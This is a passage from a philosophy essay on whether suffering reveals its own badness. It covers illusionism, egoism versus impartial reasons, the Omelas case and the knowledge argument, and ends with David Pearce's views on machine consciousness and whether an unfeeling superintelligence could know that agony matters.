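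Sinhababu could reply that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, so whoever introspects one introspects the other. He thinks this is simpler than positing two things that always occur together, and compares it to identifying water with H2O. But people drank water long before they learned that it was H2O. He also infers the identity partly from the reliability argument, so he can't use that inference to support one of that argument's premises. *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* defends the identity separately, by arguing that pleasure is what every possible moral perceiver should hope for. If that defense works, though, it establishes the goodness of pleasure through a theory about moral feelings rather than through introspection alone.

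So evolution explains the cook's feeling well without giving her any reason to doubt that she has it. Her belief that the feeling is *bad* is harder to defend. If she means only that the feeling is unpleasant, the evolutionary explanation doesn't undermine her belief, but an antirealist shares it. If she means more than that, nobody has yet shown that the extra part comes from the feeling.

### If there are no felt qualities

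All of these replies assume that the cook's pain feels like something. Illusionists about consciousness deny this, at least in the sense philosophers usually intend. They agree that when she touches the stove, her brain enters a state that makes her cry out, long for relief and judge that the pain feels awful. But they think the state has no felt quality and introspection misrepresents it as having one. The philosopher Galen Strawson has objected that if the illusionist Daniel Dennett is right, no one has ever really suffered.

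François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, takes this worry seriously in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019). He asks what makes suffering bad if there are no felt qualities, and distinguishes two claims. The weaker is that some common felt qualities are enough to make a situation good or bad, or would be if they existed. The stronger adds that nothing else in the world is enough.

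To support the weaker idea, Kammerer imagines Piotr, who wakes every night, spends an hour paralysed by the worst pain conceivable, then goes back to sleep and forgets it completely. The pain doesn't affect his behaviour or his later life, yet almost everyone thinks it is bad because of how it feels. An illusionist can agree, just as people who don't believe in dragons can agree that dragons would be frightening. The illusionist then has three options.

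One option is to accept both that only felt qualities could make anything good or bad and that there are no felt qualities. It follows that nothing is good or bad. Kammerer calls this the nihilist option and does not assume it is false, but it would overturn every judgment about value that people make.

Kammerer's moderate option is to accept only the weaker idea. The illusionist can say that the cook's brain state is somewhat bad, perhaps because it includes a frustrated desire for the state to end. Kammerer supports this by imagining Piotr's "zombie" twin, who is physically identical to him and feels nothing, but still judges every night that everything is awful and longs for it to stop. Some people would pity the twin. However, felt pain, if it existed, would have been worse, so torture and factory farming are less bad than people thought. The difference between conscious and unconscious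 pain also shrinks, since both may involve frustrated desires, and sentient animals lose some of their special standing.

The illusionist could take the conservative option and reject both. This may avoid those results, but she then has to deny that Piotr's nights are bad because of how they feel. She could say they are bad because he wants them to stop. Kammerer tests this by imagining Andrei, whose brain and behaviour match Piotr's exactly but who feels only bliss. If desire made pain bad regardless of feeling, Andrei's nights would be as bad as Piotr's, which Kammerer finds unacceptable. The illusionist could also say that the illusion of feeling is too strong for anyone to judge these cases properly. Kammerer thinks this is her best reply, but he doubts that the intuition about Piotr fades even when a person is most convinced of illusionism.

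Kammerer leans towards the moderate option. This option is less drastic than Strawson's remark suggests, because something bad still happens to the cook. But none of the options is compatible with self-intimation. A person who believes in felt qualities can admit that introspection sometimes misleads her and still rely on it, much as she relies on her eyes. An illusionist thinks introspection is systematically wrong about what pain is like, so she has little reason to trust it about how bad pain is, and she has to reject R2 as well.

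An illusionist can still accept much of what Pearce says about how suffering seems. Kammerer doubts that people notice first that they are in pain and then, separately, that it is bad, because it would then be easy to conceive of a pain that was good in itself, and it isn't. He thinks introspection presents pain as bad from the start, much as someone who hallucinates a dragon sees it as scaly. So the illusionist can say that if agony were as it seems, it would be bad by its nature. But she needs another way to find out whether the *actual* brain state is bad, and Kammerer expects finding one to be the hardest part of the challenge. He is drawn to empathy, the direct sense that someone else is in a bad way, but he notes that people can also feel empathy for inanimate objects.

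Weak illusionism is the view that felt qualities exist but lack some of the features they seem to have. Kammerer thinks this view is unstable, and it would not reassure a hedonic realist anyway. If she accepts that pain seems to have features it lacks, she needs a reason to think that its badness is not one of them.

Someone could also use the challenge against illusionism, by arguing that Piotr's nights are bad because of how they feel, so they must feel like something, and illusionism is therefore false. Kammerer agrees that such an argument is possible, but says its first step needs support from something other than introspection, which illusionists have already rejected as a guide to pain. The cook may fairly reply that she is more certain that her hand hurts than she could be of any theory that denies it. This is a good reason to reject illusionism, but an antirealist shares her certainty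 that her hand hurts and can still doubt that the pain is bad.

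## From one person's suffering to reasons for everyone

Suppose the antirealists are wrong, and the cook's burned hand shows her that her pain is bad. She then has a reason to take a painkiller. But the master of the household cannot feel her pain, and it isn't obvious that he has any reason to bring her the painkiller. Pearce thinks he does, and several philosophers have tried to prove it.

### "Bad for her" and "bad"

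The master could agree that the burn is bad *for the cook* but deny that it is simply *bad*. If it is bad for her, it makes her life worse and gives her a reason to be rid of it. If it is bad without qualification, it makes the world worse, and anyone who could stop it has some reason to do so. Realism doesn't rule out the master's position, because it could be an objective fact, whatever the household believes, that the burn gives a reason to the cook and to nobody else.

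Rachels takes from Sidgwick a distinction between two kinds of egoist. One says that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe. He is easy to refute, because other people's happiness must then be just as good from that point of view. The other says only that he ought to make his own happiness his ultimate aim, and Sidgwick could find no argument that would persuade him. This consistent egoist thinks the cook's pain is as bad for her as his own would be for him, and he would advise her to take the painkiller. But he denies that he has a reason to fetch it for her, unless relieving her pain would also benefit him.

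Korsgaard argues that someone who torments a stranger should ask how he would like the same treatment. He would resent it, she thinks, and his resentment would imply that his tormentor had a reason to stop. Rachels thinks a consistent egoist can resist this argument too. The egoist would hate being tormented and want it to stop because *he* was the victim, but that doesn't commit him to caring about other victims.

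Few people are egoists of this kind. Many more think they have some reason to relieve other people's pain and a stronger reason to relieve their own. If the cook's pain is simply bad, as Rachels believes, these people are mistaken too, because nobody's pain matters more merely because of whose it is.

### Pain without the thought of its owner

Nagel tried to show that pain is simply bad by asking what a person in pain is aware of. On his account in *The View from Nowhere*, which Rachels quotes and criticises, the cook can separate her pain in thought from the fact that it is hers, and it will seem no less dreadful. Even if she had no idea of herself as one person among others, the pain would still strike her as bad. Nagel infers that its badness doesn't depend on whose pain it is, and so neither does the reason for her to have morphine. The master can recognise that reason as well as she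 can.

Rachels accepts the conclusion but not the argument. An egoist can say that if the cook forgot who she was, she would not know whom the pain was bad for, but it could still be bad only for whoever had it. The egoist would be wrong if a pain could be dreadful with nobody feeling it, but such a pain is probably impossible.

Rachels offers his own version of the argument:

1. The most basic evidence that the cook's pain is bad is her experience of it.
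2. In that experience, what seems bad to her is *this pain*, not *my pain*.
3. So she has a reason to end it because this pain is bad, and ending it would stop a bad thing.
4. The pain would be "just as stopped" if somebody else ended it.
5. So other people have the same reason to end it.

The egoist will want to replace "this pain is bad" with "my pain is bad" in the third step. Rachels replies that even an egoist should begin with what the experience is like, and that what seems bad in it doesn't include the thought of whose experience it is. He hopes this reply will beat the egoist on "his home turf", without asking him to take up the point of view of the universe.

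But a reason can depend on something missing from a person's evidence. The cook can look out of the window and think "it's raining" without thinking about where she is, but the rain she sees is a reason to take an umbrella only for people going out nearby. Similarly, she could experience her pain as just *bad* when it is in fact bad only for her, because she never feels anyone else's pain to contrast it with.

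Rachels could answer that we have other grounds for thinking that rain is local, but none for thinking that the badness of pain is. The obvious candidate for such grounds is that people are separate from one another. The philosopher David Brink argues that this separateness makes it unreasonable to expect anyone to make sacrifices without compensation. Rachels asks why the separateness of the sexes wouldn't then make it unreasonable for a man to make sacrifices that don't benefit men. The challenge is fair, though many people will feel that the boundary between two people matters in a way that the boundary between the sexes does not.

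### Ignoring the same quality in somebody else

Hewitt has an argument that the boundary between people doesn't matter either. It starts from her theory that badness is a felt quality:

1. The badness of the cook's pain is a simple feeling that this ought not to be happening.
2. That feeling includes no instruction about what to do, and no mention of who should do it.
3. It gives people reasons to act only because some of the things they could do would cause it or prevent it.
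4. So how much reason a person has to prevent it depends on how well he can prevent it, not on whether he will feel it.

If the master can stop the pain as easily as the cook can, he has as much reason to. Someone who attends only to his own pain is arbitrarily ignoring other instances of the same quality. Hewitt allows that the cook is usually the best person to look after her own hand, and that people do more good by concentrating on what they can affect, but these are practical reasons for a division of labour.

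The second premise is the weak point. A feeling that doesn't refer to anyone in particular doesn't refer to *everyone* either, so it leaves open whether everyone has a reason to stop the pain or only the person feeling it. Similarly, an unaddressed note that reads "this must stop" might be meant for whoever finds it or only for the person who wrote it. Hewitt thinks that pain feels like something that anyone who could help ought to stop, but she concedes that people's introspection may differ on this and may reflect the theories they already hold.

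She also argues from Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit imagines a series of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells with copies of Greta Garbo's at the age of thirty, until none of his own are left. He clearly survives in the first case and not in the last, but it is hard to believe that one extra cell ever makes the difference. Parfit concludes that being the same person over time consists in connections such as memory and character, which come in degrees, and that there is no deeper fact about it.

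Hewitt asks how many cells the surgeons could replace before the patient's future pain stopped giving Parfit a reason to prevent it. The egoist can hardly name a number. He might say that the reason weakens as the patient becomes less like Parfit, but Hewitt thinks this is as arbitrary as making it depend on the colour of the shirt the patient will be wearing.

The egoist can resist this. The cook's memories and plans connect her to the woman who will wake up with a bandaged hand tomorrow, and many people think such connections are why they care about tomorrow. A shirt provides no such connection. But with this reply, the egoist can no longer claim that the line between himself and others is perfectly sharp. If he instead cares only about his present self, he will find it hard to explain why he should ever go to the dentist to prevent pain later.

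### How every possible being should feel

Sinhababu approaches the question without relying on what the cook's pain tells her. His universality argument concerns the feelings of all possible "moral perceivers", meaning any beings that could have feelings like hope or horror and take them to represent the world. It has three premises, which he states for pleasure:

- **U1.** Something is good if and only if it should please every possible moral perceiver.
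- **U2.** Something should please a perceiver if and only if it makes that perceiver's pleasure accurate.
- **U3.** What makes pleasure accurate for every possible moral perceiver is pleasure, and nothing else.

It follows that pleasure is goodness. The same reasoning is supposed to show that displeasure is badness, so the master ought to feel bad about the cook's burn, and so should any other creature that can.

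U2 treats feelings as a kind of perception. Someone who looks at a triangle should see three sides, in the sense that her experience would then match what is there. Sinhababu thinks that guilt, hope and horror can match or fail to match the world in the same way. U3 is about what makes them match. He says that a quotation is accurate when it repeats the speaker's words, and that "vroom vroom" is accurate to the extent that it sounds like a car. By the same standard, the pleasure in hoping that the cook will enjoy her dinner is accurate because it resembles the pleasure she will get from it.

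He prefers this standard because it gives the same answer for everyone. If a feeling were accurate about whatever usually caused it, or whatever the perceiver's culture approved of, different beings could have accurate feelings about different things, and there would be no universal morality. But a consistent egoist doesn't believe in a universal morality, so that gives him no reason to choose this standard. Sameness also doesn't suit every feeling, since fear seems accurate when there is danger, even though danger is not a kind of fear.

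The standard also has an odd consequence. Sinhababu says that closer resemblance makes a feeling more accurate, so the most accurate response to agony would be agony. A nurse who weeps uncontrollably over the cook's hand would be responding to it more accurately than one who is mildly sorry and dresses the wound. Sinhababu could say that the second nurse does more good, and that this matters more than how accurate her feelings are. But accuracy is a standard for feelings, not for actions, so it doesn't explain why she should do anything. He answers that an action is right if everyone should be proud of it. The egoist could reply that he doesn't care whether his pride is accurate. He may have learned that his indifference is a kind of misperception, but he still hasn't been given a reason to fetch the painkiller.

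### "Science suggests I'm not special"

Pearce gave the shortest argument on The Philosophy Forum, an online message board. He wrote that agony and despair are by their nature disvaluable for him, and that science suggests he is not special, so they are disvaluable for all sentient beings anywhere. He thinks most people fail to see this because of limits on human knowledge, which he calls "highly genetically adaptive" in the Pearce and Joy interview, meaning that they helped our ancestors reproduce. Each of us feels only our own pain, so it seems to be the pain that matters. On this view, favouring oneself is an illusion of perspective, a bit like thinking that a nearby lamp is brighter than a star.

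Metaphysician Undercover, a poster on the forum, objected that science suggests the opposite, that each person is distinct. On this view, Pearce's feelings about his own agony can't show what is disvaluable for anyone else. Pearce replied that animals with a pleasure-pain axis share the same ancient genes, nerve pathways and neurotransmitters for pain, and react to harm in similar ways. He hopes surgeons will one day be able to link two brains temporarily, so that one person could feel part of what another feels and test the claim directly.

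This is a good answer to someone who doubts that other people suffer, but Pearce's conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean either that each being's agony is disvaluable *for that being* or that it is disvaluable for everybody. Shared genes support the first reading, which a consistent egoist already accepts while rejecting the second.

Another participant in the same thread, who described himself as mostly an ethical egoist, made the point with a hot stove. He would ask a philosopher who doubted that suffering was bad to put a hand on the stove, but showing the philosopher *somebody else's* hand on it wouldn't remove the doubt. So the best demonstration that suffering is bad seems to work only for one's own suffering. Pearce had already told him that other people's suffering is no less real for being out of reach, and that no one's here and now has special status in science. The egoist can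 agree and still hold that his own suffering gives him reasons that other people's doesn't, just as each of us has a reason to go home to our own house even though its location has no special status in physics.

The appeal to perspective weakens one argument for egoism. If evolution would have made our own pain seem the most important whether or not it was, then its seeming so is poor evidence that it is. But weakening that argument gives us no reason to believe that everyone's pain counts equally. Pearce and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have debated a separate question, whether a person who saw through the illusion would start to care about others.

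So a consistent egoist can resist all these arguments, although he has little to say in favour of his view. Rachels looked for a good reason to favour oneself and found mainly the fact that people do favour themselves. Most realists needn't worry much about this egoist, because few people who grant that agony is objectively bad for the sufferer can believe that a passer-by has no reason at all to stop it. But if they accept that the passer-by has a reason only because they can't believe otherwise, they haven't learned from their own suffering that it gives reasons to others.

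### The child and the city

Suppose the master now accepts that everyone's suffering and pleasure give him reasons. He still has to know how to combine them. Hewitt tells him to choose whatever gives the highest total of pleasure minus suffering, which is classical utilitarianism. Pearce uses happiness only to break ties between options with equal suffering, which makes him a *lexical* negative utilitarian. The term comes from dictionary order, where a word's second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

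The two theories imply opposite verdicts on Omelas, a city from an Ursula Le Guin story that Pearce often mentions. Its joy depends on the torment of one child in a basement. Suppose the city has 100,000 other people and, on Pearce's rough scale from −10 to +10, the child is at −10 and everyone else is at +6. If they free the child, everyone, including the child, will live at a dull but painless +1.

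| | Child | Each of the 100,000 others | Pleasure minus suffering | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child stays in the basement | −10 | +6 | 599,990 | 10 |
| The child goes free | +1 | +1 | 100,001 | 0 |

Leaving the child in the basement is better by 499,989 under Hewitt's method, but freeing the child is better under Pearce's because it leaves no suffering. Pearce told Joy that negative utilitarians will always walk away from Omelas, even when the choice is "one tormented kid in a basement versus an immense joyful metropolis".

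The classical utilitarian and Pearce disagree about whether happiness can outweigh suffering, not about how awful the torment is. On these figures, three happy citizens are enough for the utilitarian to leave the child where she is. If −10 is too mild for torment, we can make it −10,000, and then 2,001 citizens are enough. For the utilitarian, the happiness of a large enough city outweighs any finite amount of torment. Pearce's verdict would be the same even if the child had only a mild headache, since he puts preventing any suffering before any amount of joy. He has also said that he would use an "OFF switch" for the world without hesitation, because a world with nobody in it contains no suffering. He adds that no such switch exists and that talking about one alienates possible allies.

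Hewitt rejects the idea that some suffering is too intense for any pleasure to outweigh. On her theory, value is something concrete in experiences, and concrete things add up. If there is a penny in each corner of a table, there are at least four pennies on the table. To count value in any other way, we would need to know some further fact about it, and she thinks nobody knows one.

She uses this argument against Parfit's suggestion that extra happiness might add less and less value to the world once there is plenty of it. A fifth slice of pizza is worth less than the first because pizza is good for what it does to the person eating it. But a happy experience is good for how it feels, and how it feels doesn't depend on how many other people are happy. She therefore accepts what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better,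 much larger population in which every life is barely worth living.

The pennies don't settle the case of the city, though. By counting, we can learn that it contains a great many pleasures and one torment, but not how many pleasures would make up for the torment, or whether any number could. Hewitt thinks goodness and badness are the two ends of a single dimension, so that one can be subtracted from the other. But not everything on a single dimension can be added. If we pour two cups of water at 40°C into a jug, the volumes add but the temperature stays at 40°C. We would need to know whether value behaves like temperature or like volume, and neither the child nor the citizens can tell by attending to how they feel, because none of them feels the total.

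Pearce doesn't get his answer from experience either. He told Joy he shares the intuition that the worst suffering is far worse than the greatest pleasure is good, "especially given my NU ethics and personal experience of life". So he suspects his theory may be influencing his intuition. He also gives some evidence against the intuition: starving rats won't cross an electrified grid to reach food, but they will cross it to stimulate the reward system in their brains. Even if the intuition is right, it only justifies giving torment a bigger number, which, as we have seen, doesn't save the child.

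Pearce's position also contains a tension. When another member of the forum pointed out that athletes put up with pain for fitness or to win, Pearce argued that there can't be several independent kinds of value, because people would then need a further scale to regulate trade-offs between them. He thinks the pleasure-pain axis is that scale. But his ethics doesn't allow anyone to trade suffering for pleasure, so he makes very little use of the scale to regulate trade-offs.

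Rachels reaches a third position from similar evidence. He agrees that pleasures are good and unpleasant experiences bad for everyone, but he denies that "hedonically better than" is transitive. On his view, one outcome can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. If he is right, we could not rank every outcome by a single total.

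All three philosophers presumably know what pain and joy are like, and they agree that experience is evidence that pain is bad. Their disagreement therefore gives no reason to doubt that suffering discloses its badness, just as two people's different guesses at the number of speckles on a hen give no reason to doubt that it has speckles. But the disagreement is a strong reason to doubt that suffering discloses "the world's inbuilt metric" in enough detail to settle when a pain is worth it. Even someone who has felt both torment and joy needs a theory to decide about the child in the basement.

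### Other things that might count

One reason to sympathise with Pearce's verdict about the child may have little to do with the priority of suffering. In the story, people *keep* the child in the basement, and many of us think nobody may do that to a child for other people's benefit. To separate the two ideas, suppose that a mineral in the city's water makes everyone cheerful but gives one child with a rare illness terrible pain. Nobody has done anything wrong, and the city must decide whether to filter the mineral out. Some people will still be sure that it should. Others may be less sure, in which case part of what troubled them about the original case was how the citizens treated the child.

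Hewitt doesn't accept a basic duty of this kind, because she thinks nobody has explained what such a duty would be or how people could know about it. But other philosophers argue that we have duties to people that don't depend on their pleasures and pains. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that a being could matter morally even if nothing could feel good or bad to it. He imagines Artemis, perhaps an alien or a robot, who thinks carefully about what she has reason to do, judges well, knows the relevant facts and acts on her own judgments, but has no emotions, moods, pleasures or pains. Mogensen thinks nothing can benefit or harm her, because nothing can be good for someone who feels nothing about it. He argues that we can still wrong her by interfering with her ability to run her own life.

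His first argument is that we already recognise such wrongs among humans. If you secretly add a little meat to your vegan housemate's lentil stew, you wrong her, even if the meat is good for her and she never finds out. His second argument uses Chalmers's "Vulcans", imagined conscious beings much like us who never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. Mogensen thinks it would plainly be wrong to kill any number of them to give a hamster a huckleberry, and that their autonomy, their capacity to govern themselves, best explains why. He doesn't think consciousness alone would explain it, because he doubts that a sea creature whose whole mental life was one low, muffled tone would matter much, if at all.

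Pearce would have to disagree. He wrote on the forum that mattering depends on the pleasure-pain axis, and Vulcans don't have one. Unless their deaths affected somebody who could suffer, the hamster's enjoyment of the huckleberry would count for more than all of them. He could reasonably suspect that the example misleads us, because it is hard to imagine people with plans and projects without also imagining that they would be upset to lose them. Sinhababu could go further and dismiss the intuition, since he trusts no source of moral belief except introspection. Pearce can't easily do the same, because he himself relies on an intuition about an imaginary city.

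Mogensen doesn't deny that suffering matters, and a hedonic value realist who isn't a hedonist could accept everything he says. She would then have to weigh suffering against something that suffering doesn't reveal. Suppose the cook, after thinking it over, refuses morphine because she wants a clear head when her friend's family visits. The nurse can see she is in agony and could slip the drug into her tea. The cook's pain is a reason to do it and her refusal is a reason not to, but attending to the pain in her hand won't show her how much her refusal counts.

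## Whether a mind that cannot suffer could know that suffering is bad

Mogensen imagines Artemis, who judges well and knows the relevant facts, but to whom nothing has ever felt good or bad. If people learn that suffering is bad by suffering, it is doubtful that she could know *all* the relevant facts. She could then watch the cook press her own palm to the stove, and understand what the heat did to every nerve in the cook's hand, without knowing that anything bad had happened.

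### Mary and the first burn

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who studies colour vision from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white monitor. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes. When she leaves the room and sees one, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson inferred that some facts are not physical, which contradicts physicalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* also describes Jackson's example of Fred, who sees a colour that nobody else can. We couldn't learn what that colour looks like to him by studying his brain.

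Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new *normative* knowledge, which is knowledge of what is good or bad or of what there is reason to do. Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, summarises the claim as saying that the person learns why pain is bad and why people should not inflict it, as well as what it is like. In Mørch's own version of the story, Mary has never been able to feel bodily pain. She works out a cure for her condition, takes it, and then burns her hand.

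Kahane argues against internalism about practical reason, the view that a person's reasons depend on her own desires and motives. Mary's case shows the difficulty. In her laboratory, she already knew which stimuli people want to stop. If the badness of pain were only a matter of what people want, she would apparently have had nothing left to learn about it.

An internalist can answer that the burn gave Mary a strong new desire, and with it a new reason, rather than teaching her something that was already true. To test this, we could ask Mary what she now thinks about burns that other people suffered before her cure. If she has only gained a desire about her own hand, she has learned nothing about those burns. If she has learned that pain is bad, she should realise that they were bad too, and that she missed this when she studied them so calmly. Most of us would expect her to say something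 like "I had no idea," but so would a nihilist, because she had no idea how much burns hurt.

### What the burn adds

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists several assumptions that Jackson's argument needs. One is that Mary gains information when she leaves the room, not just an ability or acquaintance with a colour. Another is that this information is new, not old information in a new form. We can also question both assumptions in the case of pain.

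Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis thought that Mary gains only abilities, such as recognising, remembering and imagining an experience. In Lewis's example, someone who has tasted Vegemite can predict whether he would take a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Similarly, Mary can now imagine the cook's night with a throbbing hand. If she gains only abilities, that doesn't seem to help the realist, because being able to imagine a burn is different from knowing that it is bad. But *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that even if Mary gains only abilities, it doesn't follow that she has learned no fact.

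Other physicalists, including Brian Loar and David Papineau, think that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. The philosopher John Perry illustrates how this can happen with a story in which he follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper who is making the mess, until he notices that the torn bag is in his own trolley. If he had forgotten his name, he could have known that John Perry was making a mess and gone on searching. When he realises "it's me", his behaviour changes completely, although the mess is the same. Perhaps Mary already knew about a certain brain state, and now knows it by being in it.

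McGinn's *Sensations Objectified* reverses Jackson's story. Billy knows everything about how pain feels, but he lives in a tank without outer senses. When he gets out and sees a brain and its C-fibres, the nerve fibres that are philosophers' stock example of the physical basis of pain, he learns something, as Mary does. If Mary's discovery shows that experiences are more than physical, Billy's should show that C-fibres are more than pain. McGinn thinks the case at least illustrates that some concepts depend on perception. It also suggests that someone's surprise at meeting a thing in a new way is weak evidence about how many facts there are.

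A hedonic value realist doesn't need to settle this dispute. Lee argues that someone who knows pain only as a pattern of neural activity isn't in a position to know that anything bad is happening, because she doesn't know how it feels. He thinks this could be true whether the neural fact and the felt fact are one fact or two. Either way, someone who has never felt pain lacks the evidence that the cook has.

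The realist faces a more serious problem. Mørch thinks that after the burn Mary would say she now understands why people try to avoid pain, which is a claim about what people do, not about value. Scientists explain laws of chemistry by laws of physics and eventually reach laws they can't explain, but somebody who knows how a burn feels doesn't go on to ask why people avoid that feeling. Mørch also imagines Maya, who knows almost nothing about pain until she steps on a nail. Maya can predict at once that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have some other reason to put up with it, though we normally learn such regularities from many observations. Mørch argues that new abilities or concepts might explain Maya's prediction, but not why the behaviour now makes sense to her. On her view, pain itself has the power to make people try to avoid it.

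Mørch doesn't deny that Mary also learns something about value. But an antirealist can use Mørch's account to explain well why Kahane's example is so persuasive. When Mary burns her hand, she discovers something important that explains why people dread burns. Since realists and antirealists can both accept this, our confidence that she has learned *something* is poor evidence that she has learned that pain is bad.

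### Taking other people's word for it

Mary presumably believed that pain was bad long before her cure, because everybody told her so. If the badness of pain is a fact, it is hard to see why she couldn't have known it this way, just as people who have never been to Antarctica know that it is cold there. Her burn would then give her direct evidence for something she had taken on trust, and perhaps an understanding of why it was true.

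Testimony about badness is harder to check than testimony about colour. A man blind from birth can find out that sighted people independently agree about which tomatoes are red, and that the red ones are softer and sweeter. Before her cure, Mary could likewise check that people who say "it hurts" pull away and pay for anaesthetics. These checks confirm that pain is unpleasant and that people hate it, but they don't help her decide whether it is also objectively bad. A realist and a nihilist with identical burns will give her opposite answers to that question.

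Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, imagines a tribe of rationalists blind from birth. One takes a drug that gives him visual experiences, and he becomes convinced that they are hugely significant. He can't persuade the others, who think he sounds psychotic. Pearce's point is that he is right. But the others can't distinguish him from a mystic who is wrong, so they are reasonable to be unimpressed. Someone who had never felt anything unpleasant would be in a similar position when sufferers told her that suffering mattered.

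People born unable to feel pain can still suffer. They may burn themselves without noticing, but they can be lonely, frightened, bored or heartbroken. They know what an unpleasant experience is like, so they can infer that the pain of a burn must be something like grief located in the body. The strength of this inference depends on whether the pain and the grief share a felt quality. If they do, as Hewitt thinks, these people already know the part of pain that matters, and lack only the burning and stabbing sensations. If unpleasant experiences have nothing in common except that people dislike them, those born without pain learn less from the comparison.

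Their condition therefore shows, at most, that people can learn that suffering is bad without feeling bodily pain. Most people have to make similar inferences. Someone who has had headaches but has never been badly burned can know that a severe burn is awful, though she may greatly underestimate *how* awful. Artemis has no such experience to infer from. If, as Hewitt holds, the idea of badness comes from feeling bad, she would not even fully understand what people were telling her.

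### Pearce on digital computers

Pearce thinks that today's computers are worse off than Artemis, who may at least be conscious. He calls digital computers "zombies" because, like Piotr's twin, they feel nothing. On his view, ENIAC, an early electronic computer, was not conscious in 1946, and neither was IBM's quiz-playing Watson decades later, although computing power had grown enormously. Pearce (2020) argues in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, an essay he updated in 2026, that faster classical computers, which don't rely on quantum effects for their calculations, won't be conscious either.

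His main reason is the binding problem. When the cook looks at a red kettle, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, its edges and its movement, yet she sees one kettle, in one scene, as one person. Brain damage can partly undo this unity, so that some patients cannot see motion and others can see only one object at a time. Pearce thinks 80 billion separate neurons could not produce a single subject of experience by exchanging signals, just as the population of China could not become one mind by holding hands. He thinks this would be true even if each neuron had a speck of experience of its own, which he considers possible.

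Pearce conjectures that brains are quantum computers, which would explain how many neurons can together produce the perception of a single object. In a quantum-coherent state, the parts of a system form a whole that can't be fully described by describing each part separately. He thinks a perceived object is a state of this kind, spread over many neurons. Critics object that such states can't last in a warm, noisy brain, and the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that they would disappear within about a ten-trillionth of a second. Pearce accepts that they are this brief and suggests that consciousness is an extremely rapid succession of them, like the frames of a film. In a digital computer, by contrast, quantum effects are noise that engineers design the machine to suppress.

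If Pearce is right, copying the cook's brain into software wouldn't copy her pain. He compares it to replaying one of Garry Kasparov's chess games from the written moves, which doesn't reveal how the pieces felt to the touch. He does not rule out non-biological quantum computers becoming conscious centuries or millennia from now.

Pearce calls all this speculation, though he thinks future instruments could test it. Without the quantum conjecture, his argument is much weaker. Brains evidently produce unified experience, and nobody knows how, which is a reason to be unsure whether computers could do so rather than confident that they can't.

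Informed opinion in 2025 and 2026 is divided on whether AI systems could be conscious, largely because there is no agreed theory of consciousness and so no agreed test for it. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, regardless of what the system is made of, so the right program could be conscious. Others think it depends on features of living brains that a program would lack. Many people think present systems probably feel nothing but later ones might. What a chatbot says about its feelings doesn't settle the matter, since it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Pearce admits that his reason for denying that computers are conscious is not mainstream. Whether machines are conscious also affects how people should treat them. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, argues that consciousness is what makes something a welfare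 subject, a being whose life can go well or badly for it.

### What an unfeeling optimiser would miss

Pearce uses "full-spectrum superintelligence" to mean a mind that has mastered experience as well as logic and mathematics. His six provisional requirements are that it bind its perceptions into a single world, have a self, understand other points of view, distinguish what matters from what is trivial, be able to reason in many states of consciousness (including unfamiliar ones), and have the abilities that IQ tests measure. He thinks only the last of these will clearly improve with faster computers.

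Pearce thinks that a superintelligence must know what matters, and that the pleasure-pain axis supplies the standard of importance. He imagines programming an unfeeling machine to convert all available matter into either bliss or misery. It would carry out either instruction equally well, and "can't know or care" what it was doing. Such a machine might have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and give boiling in oil the lowest number. But on his view, it could rank that outcome last without finding out that it is terrible. He argues that a being that can't find this out is no more superintelligent than one that can't grasp the second law of thermodynamics.

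This follows partly from how Pearce defines intelligence. On the common definition, which he mentions, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a machine could have a great deal of it without ever feeling a burn. He replies that a machine could not fully predict people unless it understood why they think and talk about their experiences, and that calculating their behaviour atom by atom would take longer than the age of the universe. But it wouldn't need to work atom by atom. Maya can predict from a single nail that people will avoid pain, and a machine could predict the same from millions of records of people avoiding it. Pearce says it is probably safest to be agnostic about whether machines will ever match human skill at reading minds.

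So his argument gives little reason to expect an unfeeling machine to be incompetent, but if realism is true, it gives a better reason to expect the machine to miss something that sufferers know. This limits how far he can disagree with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He says an unfeeling machine could treat sentient beings well or badly, so he accepts that great cognitive power in such a machine can serve almost any goal.

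Pearce also claims that scepticism about the importance of suffering is "feasible only in its absence". The nihilist with a burned hand is a problem for this claim. Plenty of people have been in agony and later doubted that it matters, even if perhaps nobody doubts it at the time. So the experience of suffering, which the unfeeling machine lacks, is evidently not enough to convince everyone that suffering matters.

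### Which minds realism can reach

Realists who agree that suffering is objectively bad can still disagree about which minds could find this out.

| How a mind can know that suffering is bad | Minds that could know it |
|---|---|
| Only by suffering | Those that have suffered |
| By suffering, or by trusting those who have | Those that can also understand sufferers' reports and have reason to believe them |
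| By reflection, as with mathematics | Any that can reason well enough, whatever they feel |

The more strictly a realist ties the knowledge that suffering is bad to the feeling of suffering, the fewer minds she can expect to share it. On the strictest view, neither Artemis nor an unfeeling computer could have this knowledge, however long they thought about it. A future computer that could suffer might have it, but nobody yet knows whether computers can be conscious. A realist who allows for testimony or reflection can expect more minds to share the knowledge, but she has to accept that suffering is only one source of it and explain why a mind that had never suffered should believe a realist over a nihilist.

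The strict view also causes trouble for Pearce's own project. The engineered descendants he hopes for would never have suffered. They would know that a steep drop in their bliss is a change for the worse, and they might extrapolate to states below hedonic zero, but they would have no more direct evidence that agony is bad than Mary had in her laboratory. Pearce also hopes that a full-spectrum superintelligence will understand every possible point of view, including those of beings that still suffer elsewhere in the universe. To understand them as he thinks it should, it would presumably have to feel some of what they feel, but its designers would have removed its capacity to do that.

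## Whether an agent that knew suffering is bad would have to care

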